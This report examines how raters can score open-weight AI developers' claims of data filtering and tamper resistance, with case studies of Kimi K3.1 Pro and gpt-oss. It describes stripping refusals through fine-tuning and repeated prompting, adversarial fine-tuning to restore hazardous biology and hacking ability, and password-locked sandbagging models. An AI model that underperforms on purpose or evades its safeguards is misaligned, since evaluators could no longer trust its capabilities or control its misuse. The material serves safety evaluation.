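# Scoring Unverifiable Data-Filtering and Tamper-Resistance Claims by Open-Weight AI Developers

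## What do filtering and tamper-resistance claims say, and why do ratings care?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall it after release. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have released language models this way. A release usually comes with a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and safety features. Some developers state in the model card that they removed dangerous material from the training data, or that they trained the model so that its safeguards would survive modification. Organisations that grade AI developers on safety must decide how much credit to give these claims, often without being able to check them.

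### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the final weights hold what the model has learned.

Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and datasets. This matters for filtering claims because they describe the dataset, which outsiders usually can't see.

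The release is also permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

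Open weights let researchers study a model directly, hospitals or law firms run it without sending data to anyone, and developers with little money adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. The worry is that people could also use open models to cause harm, especially as the models get better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared open and closed models on hacking tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models it tested performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

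The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 days before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that had no active defenders.

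### How a model acquires knowledge, and learns to refuse

Developers train a model in stages, and dangerous material can enter at more than one of them.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and gains most of its knowledge this way. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

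Many developers then add mid-training, which Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define as any phase between pretraining and the final stages. In this phase, developers mix ordinary pretraining text with more specialised data, often code, mathematics or worked instructions. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their experimental models on 500 billion tokens (short chunks of text) in pretraining and 50 billion in mid-training.

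Post-training turns the result into a usable product. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and an automatic signal rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The signal is based on human preferences or, for subjects such as mathematics, on whether the answer is correct. Safety training uses the same methods to make the model decline harmful requests.

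Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Anyone with the weights can do it, and most people who do have ordinary purposes, such as medical note-taking. Adversarial fine-tuning is fine-tuning that aims to remove the model's safeguards or restore an ability that the developer took out.

A filtering claim may cover only some of these stages. A developer could remove virology papers from the pretraining data, reintroduce them at mid-training in a collection of scientific articles, and still truthfully say, "We filtered our pretraining data."

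### Which safeguards survive the download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users type and what the model returns, watch for patterns of misuse, and close accounts. People who download the weights run them on their own machines, where the company can't see what they do, and they can leave off any filter the developer ships with the model. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* therefore separates safeguards inside the model from external "scaffolding", which users can trivially disable. Scaffolding still has some value against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but it does little against someone determined to misuse the model.

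Refusals are a harder case because they are in the weights, which safety training adjusts so that the model declines, say, a request for help growing a pathogen. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model on examples in which it complies. Casper and colleagues note that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Sometimes retraining isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

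O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation from earlier research for why refusals are so easy to remove: fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already has and leaves those abilities intact. On this account, the refusing model still contains everything it learned about the pathogen. An attacker needs only a few training examples to remove the wrapper, because the model has nothing new to learn.

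Data filtering is the removal of material on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it. The argument for it is that an attacker cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. The attacker has to teach the model the subject, which means finding suitable text and paying for the training.

From the outside, a model that refuses dangerous questions can be hard to tell from one that lacks the knowledge to answer them, since neither gives a useful answer. Retraining quickly restores the ability in a model that refuses, but a model without the knowledge should gain it only as fast as it can learn the subject. A high refusal rate on a model card is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

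Filtering has its own weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed knowledge from the models but not their ability to use text in the prompt. An attacker who connects such a model to a search tool may therefore recover some of the missing knowledge, although the researchers note that a person with a search tool could look the material up without the model.

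The other safeguard distributed with the weights is tamper-resistant training, which is intended to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to its weights. Some methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model to withstand it. Others try to disrupt the internal signals that harmful material produces. Most of these methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous subject, so they have to suppress knowledge that filtering would have kept out.

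Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights, regardless of how the safeguard was produced. A model trained on filtered data, with no special training, may therefore resist tampering much better than a model that went through tamper-resistant training.

### One sentence, three possible claims

A developer might write in a model card, "We filtered hazardous biology data." The developer is claiming only to have filtered the data, though a hurried reader may also conclude that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon and that nobody can give it that ability.

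The developer has made a *practice claim*, a claim that it did something, but has given little detail about what it did. O'Brien and colleagues built two filters that would both fit the claim "We filtered hazardous biology data." The stricter one removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training ones. The looser one treated pretraining data the same way, but at mid-training it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and removed only 4.96% of the documents. The same claim would also fit a filter that caught a few hundred documents and missed everything in Russian. Among the large developers that had mentioned filtering, O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what they had removed, how, how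 much, or how they had judged the result.

A developer making an *effect claim* goes further and states that the practice lowered a dangerous ability in the released model. The developer would have to write something like "our model answers 30% of the questions on a hazardous-biology test correctly, and an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data answers 50%" (these figures are invented too). Two models trained alike except for the filtering or defence are a matched pair. Without the second model, a low score is hard to interpret, because a small or poorly trained model would score low even without the filtering or defence.

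Scores on WMDP-Bio, a widely used four-option test of biology knowledge related to weapons, also need careful interpretation, because a model can do fairly well while knowing little biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while blind guessing would give 25%.

A developer can filter its training data without achieving the intended effect. The filter may miss documents, or the model may acquire the dangerous knowledge at a later stage. The model might also piece that knowledge together from text that looks harmless, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. They also cite a test that found one filter, applied to gpt-oss, ineffective.

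The third kind is a *robustness claim*, that the lowered ability or the safeguard survives tampering. This claim is incomplete without an attack budget, which is the data, training steps, computing power and number of attempts that the test allowed the attacker. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make the attack onerous. If they are right, "tamper-resistant" has no definite meaning without a budget. A large number of training steps is not reassuring in itself because, as they observe, thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding the data would be.

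"We applied tamper-resistant training" is a practice claim, like the sentence about biology data. It is easy to mistake for a robustness claim because the method is named after the result it is hoped to produce.

### What a rater has to decide

A safety rating is a published comparison of AI developers' safety practices, and a rater is the organisation or panel that produces it. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators. A panel of seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and graded the companies from A to F in six domains. The best overall grade was a C+. The institute writes for specialists and the general public, and also for the companies, since it addresses recommendations to each one.

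One of the 37 indicators covers protections that keep fine-tuning from disabling a model's safety mechanisms. The evidence sheet for an earlier edition, Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), includes the words "No tamper-resistant safeguards" in its entry for gpt-oss, an open-weight release.

Such grades rest mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, along with a survey that five of the nine answered in 2026. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the same problem with developers' safety frameworks in general, because outsiders cannot verify that a company follows its framework or that the framework works.

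Even if every model card is truthful, a rater learns from a filtering claim only that the developer filtered something. The rater still does not know whether the filtering changed the model, or whether a few hours of fine-tuning would undo the change.

A rater can therefore make two errors. The first is to reward an empty claim, where the developer never did the work or the work achieved nothing. Readers then believe that a model anyone can download is safer than it is, and other developers learn that a claim alone earns credit. The second is to ignore a real safeguard. Filtering web-scale data costs money and can remove useful text along with hazardous text, so a developer that does it and gets the same grade as one that did nothing has less reason to do it again. This error matters because open-weight developers have few other options. UK AISI considers data curation one of the two most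 important techniques available for these models, the other being audits with full access to the model.

With the evidence held fixed, guarding against one error means accepting more of the other. Raters could strike the balance by any of three rules:

- **Stated-practice rule:** the rater gives credit when the developer says it follows the practice.
- **Attack-result rule:** the rater gives credit only after independent testers have attacked the safeguard and reported the outcome.
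- **Evidence-scaled rule:** the rater gives partial credit in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

The invented sentence about biology data would earn full credit under the stated-practice rule and none under the attack-result rule. Under the evidence-scaled rule, it would earn little or no credit unless the developer published supporting evidence.

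## What have developers claimed, and what evidence did they publish?

Moonshot AI and OpenAI have each released an open-weight model, claimed to have filtered its training data, and published a measurement of the filtering's effect. Moonshot found a modest effect and OpenAI found roughly none. Neither company has shown what happens when someone later trains the model on the removed material.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

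In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 post-trained with much more computing power and with reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Anyone can now download the model's 2.8 trillion parameters from the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

According to the launch post, as summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot says it traced the skill to security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary coding work.

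This practice claim is more informative than "we filtered our data" because it specifies the stages, which do not include pretraining. Since Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining is presumably still there. Readers of the news coverage could easily miss this, because a Reuters report, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), says Moonshot removed the data from "the training corpus", which sounds like all of it. Published accounts of the post also don't specify how Moonshot decided what counted as security material or how much it removed. That boundary is hard to draw because fixing a memory error and exploiting one take much the same knowledge.

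Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test called xdev-bench-hard. Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, reports that the test's tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), use it to run its own code in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It gets three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or output length.

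Moonshot ran the test on the released model and on a second build, made the same way but with the security data kept in. The second build solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives Moonshot's scores for two other models, 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek.

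The comparison is close to a matched pair, and Maier calls it rare. But both the test and the unfiltered build are internal to Moonshot, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.

### How much does a 9.5-point drop mean?

The answer depends on how many tasks the test has, and none of these accounts of the post gives the number. It may be 21, since each of the four scores is a whole number divided by 21, rounded to one decimal place.

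| Model | Reported score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The task count is inferred from rounded scores, and Moonshot may have used a larger test. If each task counts as solved or unsolved and all four models took the whole test, the number of tasks must be a multiple of 21 for any test with fewer than about 220 tasks. This is because a score of 33.3% requires a multiple of three and a score of 85.7% requires a multiple of seven. The test could have 21, 42 or 63 tasks, for example. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer after the data was removed.

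Chance could easily produce a gap of two tasks. If the two models were equally good, the probability of a gap at least as large as 19 out of 21 against 17 out of 21 would be about 0.66 by Fisher's exact test. The test treats the two sets of results as independent, which isn't quite right because both models attempted the same tasks. A paired test accounts for this, but it still gives 0.5 in the case most favorable to Moonshot, where the released model lost two tasks and gained none. With 42 tasks and the same success rates, Fisher's test would give about 0.35. It would take somewhat more than a hundred tasks to bring the probability below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

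The improvement over K3, from seven tasks to 17, is much easier to establish. Even if the test has only 21 tasks, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance is about 0.004. A test of that size could therefore show that Moonshot had released a model far better at writing exploits than its predecessor, but it would be too small to show that the filtering had any effect.

The filtering may still have worked, because a small test can miss a real effect and a score based on three attempts can hide one. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solved 90.5% of tasks within three attempts would succeed on about 54% of single attempts, and one that solved 81.0% would succeed on about 42%. A 12-point gap on single attempts would then shrink to 9.5 points over three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative. Publishing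 single-attempt scores with the task count would make the effect much easier to judge.

Even if the reported scores are accurate, the effect is small compared with the model's overall progress. The unfiltered build scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing the data lowered its score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Antipov reports Moonshot's explanation that better programming, debugging and long-task skills improve a model's hacking even when nobody trains it to hack. If that is right, a developer can remove the security data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, because much of the ability comes from coding data that the developer wants to keep.

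Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It does not claim to have made that capability low. According to Maier, the company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. Because this standard is relative, a small reduction can matter. On Moonshot's scores, the unfiltered build would have beaten DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, while the released model falls just short of it. If the test has 21 tasks, though, each of these gaps is a single task.

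Moonshot's evidence does not cover robustness. Before the weights were released, Antipov noted that nobody yet knew how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot had tried to weaken, and that the company had offered no independent evidence that its method would hold up. One test would be to fine-tune both builds on the same security data and measure how much training the released model needs to catch up. Only Moonshot could run this test, because no one else has both builds.

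An attacker may not need to restore what the filtering removed. The filtered model already scores 81% on a test of real flaws, which is high for a model that anyone can download. Antipov rightly warns that this does not mean it can break into eight out of ten programs, since the test supplies a hint and the vulnerable code. If fine-tuning fully reversed the filtering, the attacker would gain about 9.5 points on this test.

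Outsiders can at least measure what the released model can do. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that the older K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different test of exploit development, and outperformed GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for hacking as of June 2026. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would independently measure its ability but would not isolate the effect of the filtering.

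### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by OpenAI staff (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest account of its filtering. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

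Halving a dataset differs from filtering because it reduces the amount of biology the model is trained on without targeting the dangerous part. Scientific papers repeat one another, so half of them may still contain most of the important facts.

OpenAI looked for an effect from halving gpt-oss's biology data and found no sizable one. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data it had not halved in this way. The two perform about equally on general tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition), so o4-mini should have been better at biology if the halving had worked. Wallace and colleagues trained both models on the same mixture of data to stop refusing, then tested them and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability.

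OpenAI had no obvious reason to publish an unflattering result about its own safeguard, which makes the result easier to believe. But the comparison is weaker than Moonshot's because the models are not a matched pair, so other differences in their training could have hidden an effect. The result is also weak evidence about the CBRN filter. Wallace and colleagues describe o4-mini as a model without the halving, but they do not say it lacked the filter. If OpenAI applied similar filters to both models, the comparison could not show the filters' effect.

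### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most of the study concerns how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a capable attacker fine-tuned it. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good reinforcement-learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. The attacker lacks only the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

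The researchers first removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. OpenAI therefore knew when it released gpt-oss that this kind of tampering would remove its refusals.

To raise gpt-oss's biological ability, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser while answering public and in-house biology questions. OpenAI also built a set of laboratory protocols with errors planted by another of its models, o3, and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. On a test that asks for long written answers about creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols,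 the fine-tuned version scored below the experts' 54%.

OpenAI cared most about how fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3. It had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which, under its risk framework, a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three biology tests. It was generally the strongest of the open models compared, though its lead was often small or nonexistent. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

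For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges from competitions. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The number of attempts made a large difference, however. They estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. That many tries might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The model dates from 2025, about a year before Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack.

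The study is a well-funded attack on the model's refusals and an attempt to improve its skills, but it is a weak test of the filter because OpenAI did not give the model back the material it had removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that "adding back the documents filtered during our CBRN redaction" might have produced further gains. OpenAI was unusually well placed to try this, since it had built the filter and had the original data.

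They also suggest that their result on the halved datasets may be reassuring, because if training on twice as much biology made no visible difference, an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. This is plausible for general biology but untested for the documents that the CBRN filter caught. If it holds, the reason would be that halving the data removed little worth restoring, which is a poor argument for the safeguard.

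Outside reviewers had a limited role. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with risks from biotechnology, worked with OpenAI to run four automated biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned models performed about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues also thank SecureBio and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, for feedback. SecureBio's tests provide an outside measure of the model's capability after the attack, but OpenAI designed and ran the attack itself and did not release the resulting weights. Because gpt-oss is public, others can attack it themselves, but they cannot compare it with a version trained on the unfiltered data.

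OpenAI and Moonshot both defend their releases partly by comparing them with models that already exist. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if none is a clear increase in capability over the last. They recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

### What other releases offer

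Wallace and colleagues observe that developers of recent open-weight models estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They cite the 2024 technical reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. A refusal rate supports neither an effect claim nor a robustness claim.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. The company writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it tests its models for safety and researches whether dangerous capabilities "can be decoupled from general intelligence". It also favours staged releases, to give defenders time to prepare. The statement about decoupling describes a research question, but a hurried rater could mistake it for a claim that Inkling lacks dangerous capabilities. Moonshot's experience suggests that whether decoupling is possible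 may depend on the subject, since hacking draws heavily on general coding skill, while some biological threats may depend more on specific facts that a filter can target.

OpenAI does not claim to have used tamper-resistant training on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that in future, developers will probably need methods for preventing users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. Maier and Antipov's accounts of Moonshot's post describe data removal but no tamper-resistant training. A rater therefore has filtering claims to assess for these two releases, but no claims of tamper-resistant training.

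### Do developers still withhold their methods and results?

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere, complained about the missing details. They said companies keep pretraining details secret because they want to hide them from competitors and fear copyright lawsuits over the data.

The complaint about methods and amounts still applies to both releases. OpenAI identifies the filter it reused, but Wallace and colleagues do not explain how it works or how many documents it removed. The only quantity they give is that "several" biology datasets were roughly halved. The accounts of Moonshot's post give no quantities.

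The complaint about measured effects is no longer true of every developer. Moonshot has published a comparison with and without the data, though it is only one pair of scores on a private test. Maier proposes asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison. The reasons for secrecy that O'Brien and colleagues describe would not be much of an obstacle, since two scores and a task count reveal almost nothing about the training data.

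## How much of a claim can an outsider check?

Until more developers publish comparisons like Moonshot's, raters have to rely mostly on the model itself, which they can download, prompt and fine-tune. These tests reveal almost nothing about whether the developer filtered its data, a little about whether the filtering had an effect, and quite a lot about whether a safeguard survives an attack.

### Looking for traces of the training data

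A model's weights contain no list of the documents it learned from. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost exactly the same weights. The paper was about unlearning, in which a model's owner tries to remove the influence of someone's data and prove it. The same problem applies to filtering, because a developer cannot use the final weights to prove that it left something out.

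Outsiders can still look for statistical traces of training data through *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts each word from the words before it, because models tend to do slightly better on text they have trained on. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so stronger methods compare the result with that of a reference model that has not seen the text.

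Researchers usually summarise accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text from the training data above a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Membership inference attacks have worked poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested existing methods on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that these methods barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that the models are trained on an enormous number of documents, each used only once or a few times, so each has little effect on the model. Another is that the boundary between texts inside and outside the training data is fuzzy. A news story may be missing from the data while several near-copies are in it.

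A stronger method also had limited success. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, the largest with about a billion parameters, to run one of the strongest known methods. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, which fits the explanation that training on data only once leaves little trace to detect.

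The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so researchers can check any guess about what the models were trained on. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for making such guesses on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, from a simple method that scored only 0.59 on pretraining text.

### Why finding nothing proves so little

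A rater checking a filtering claim wants to establish that something is absent, which is harder than showing that it is present. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how often a method misses a text that was in the training data. They repeated the mid-training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with new documents added. To choose these, they sorted candidates into 7,814 pairs of similar subject, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair at random. The model from the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data apart from the insertions, gave them a nearly perfect reference model that no real outsider would have.

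Even so, when the researchers set the method to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain virology paper was in the data. A negative result would lower that probability to 49.3%. The most sensitive variant, which needed a separate threshold for each type of source, caught 31.4%, so a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to about 41%.

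Pooling evidence from many documents works much better, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) had already found. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of documents for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection when they used their near-perfect reference. They needed 87 when they used a published checkpoint from before mid-training, and a rater could easily find that many papers on a hazardous subject.

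It is hard to find similar papers for comparison that the developer definitely did not use. Papers that appeared after the model's training were not used, but they also differ in topic and vocabulary. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched comparison texts could shift the AUC by up to 0.42. Training on permitted data can also make the results misleading. In an experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers that they never inserted became easier for the model to predict, apparently because it had trained on other papers from the same source. This effect was larger than that of inserting a particular paper. A model that predicts virology papers well may therefore have trained only on ordinary biology.

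*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) objects to the whole approach for a related reason. Anyone who accuses a developer of using a text must know how often the method raises a false alarm, and an outsider can't measure this without the training set or a retrained model. Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept some other kinds of evidence, such as getting the model to reproduce the text, or showing that it memorised a unique string planted in the text beforehand. Publishers of sensitive laboratory protocols could plant such strings, although this would help only with future models.

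Even proof that one hazardous document was in the training data would not refute the claim "we filtered", because every filter misses something and a developer that gives no details has not promised to catch any particular document. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), for example, Alibaba filtered sexual content from the training data of its open-weight Wan video models, but this seems not to have prevented misuse. The paper could not assess Alibaba's method because the company had published too little about it.

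### What a test score can mean

Even if a developer proved that it had filtered its data, a rater could not tell what the model can do unless someone tested it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that researchers have not established which training content leads to which capabilities.

For hazardous biology, the usual test is WMDP-Bio (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Subject experts wrote its questions on six topics close to weapons work, including virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. The answers themselves are meant to be harmless. The assumption is that a model probably has dangerous knowledge if it has this related knowledge, and probably doesn't otherwise.

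A score well above 46% can refute a claim that the model lacks the knowledge. A model can get 46% by always picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by making one version of the test without the questions that such shortcuts solve, and another in which the model doesn't see the options. A model may also have memorised the questions, which are public, so a private test is safer.

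A high score is compatible with the weaker claim that filtering lowered the model's ability. Moonshot's released model solved 81% of the company's hacking tasks, but Moonshot claims it would have solved more without filtering.

Low scores are harder to interpret because several things besides filtering can cause them:

- **The model may be weak in general.** Tests of unrelated subjects can reveal this. If a model does well on physics and law but badly on virology, general weakness is a poor explanation.
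- **The developer may have suppressed the knowledge after training.** O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, the two were about equally good at keeping scores down.
- **The model may be underperforming on purpose.** In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that did worse on a test unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. Developers could train a model this way to make it look safe.

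Brief fine-tuning can expose hidden knowledge, because it returns quickly. If the ability returns slowly, the knowledge was probably missing, but the rater still doesn't know whether the developer filtered out virology data or never collected much of it.

How people use a model is another hint about whether its training data was filtered. *Video Deepfake Abuse* compared three generations of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found less sexual use of the models whose developer had filtered sexual images from the training data. But the generations differ in many other ways, and people may have avoided a model for reasons unrelated to the filter.

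### Why a matched pair settles the cause

A weak architecture or too little general biology in the training data would lower both scores in a matched pair equally, so neither can explain a gap between them. The gap reflects the filter's effect and random variation between training runs. Training several models of each kind would show how large that variation is.

Filtered and unfiltered models should be compared after the same amount of training. If a developer deletes 9% of the documents and trains on what is left, the filtered model gets less training as well as less hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by repeating some of the remaining documents, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They released both the filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can repeat their comparison with a different test.

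Few outsiders could train an unfiltered counterpart to a commercial developer's filtered model, because they would need the developer's data and computing budget. The developer also has reasons not to train or share one, since a second full training run is expensive and publishing the more dangerous unfiltered model would defeat the purpose of the filter. Moonshot's comparison was presumably much cheaper than two full runs, because it removed material only from later training stages and both versions could start from the same pretrained model.

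A developer could also train a pair of small models with the same filter and publish both, but the result might not carry over to the full-sized model. Casper and colleagues note that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. A large model might learn a good deal from the few hazardous documents that slip through, even if a small one learns nothing from them.

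### One successful attack is enough

Outsiders are much better placed to check robustness, because they can download the model, fine-tune it on hazardous text and measure what it has learned, just as an attacker would. One successful attack within the claimed budget refutes the claim, even if many others failed. If every attack fails, the safeguard has withstood only those attacks at that budget, and a more inventive attacker or one with a larger budget might still break it.

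An attack that uses more fine-tuning than a tamper-resistance claim covers does not refute the claim. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filtered models resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Someone who restored the filtered-out knowledge with three billion tokens would not have contradicted them.

Failed attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ten failures in ten runs of the same attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, five attempts would have had a 59% chance of producing no successes.

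Repeating one attack also doesn't show whether a model would withstand a different one. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood fine-tuning alone, but not fine-tuning combined with hazardous passages in the prompt. An attack can also fail because it was badly set up, for example with a poorly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Testers can check for this by running the same attack on a comparable model without the safeguard. If it fails there as well, the attack was probably badly set up.

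### What a developer could open up

A developer that wants credit for its filtering can let an auditor inspect the data pipeline, the series of programs that collect, filter and mix the training data. The auditor could read the filter's code, check how many documents it removed at each stage, and look for later steps that bring hazardous material back. The auditor may also have enough computing power to rerun the filter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, using less than 1% of the computing power that training took, though a commercial developer's dataset could be many times larger.

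Reading a random sample of the documents that survived filtering could leave many hazardous ones undetected. If an auditor read 3,000 and found nothing hazardous, up to 0.1% of the rest could still be hazardous, at 95% confidence, which is 300,000 documents in a dataset of 300 million. Sampling from documents that contain suspicious terms would be better, because filtering mistakes are most likely there.

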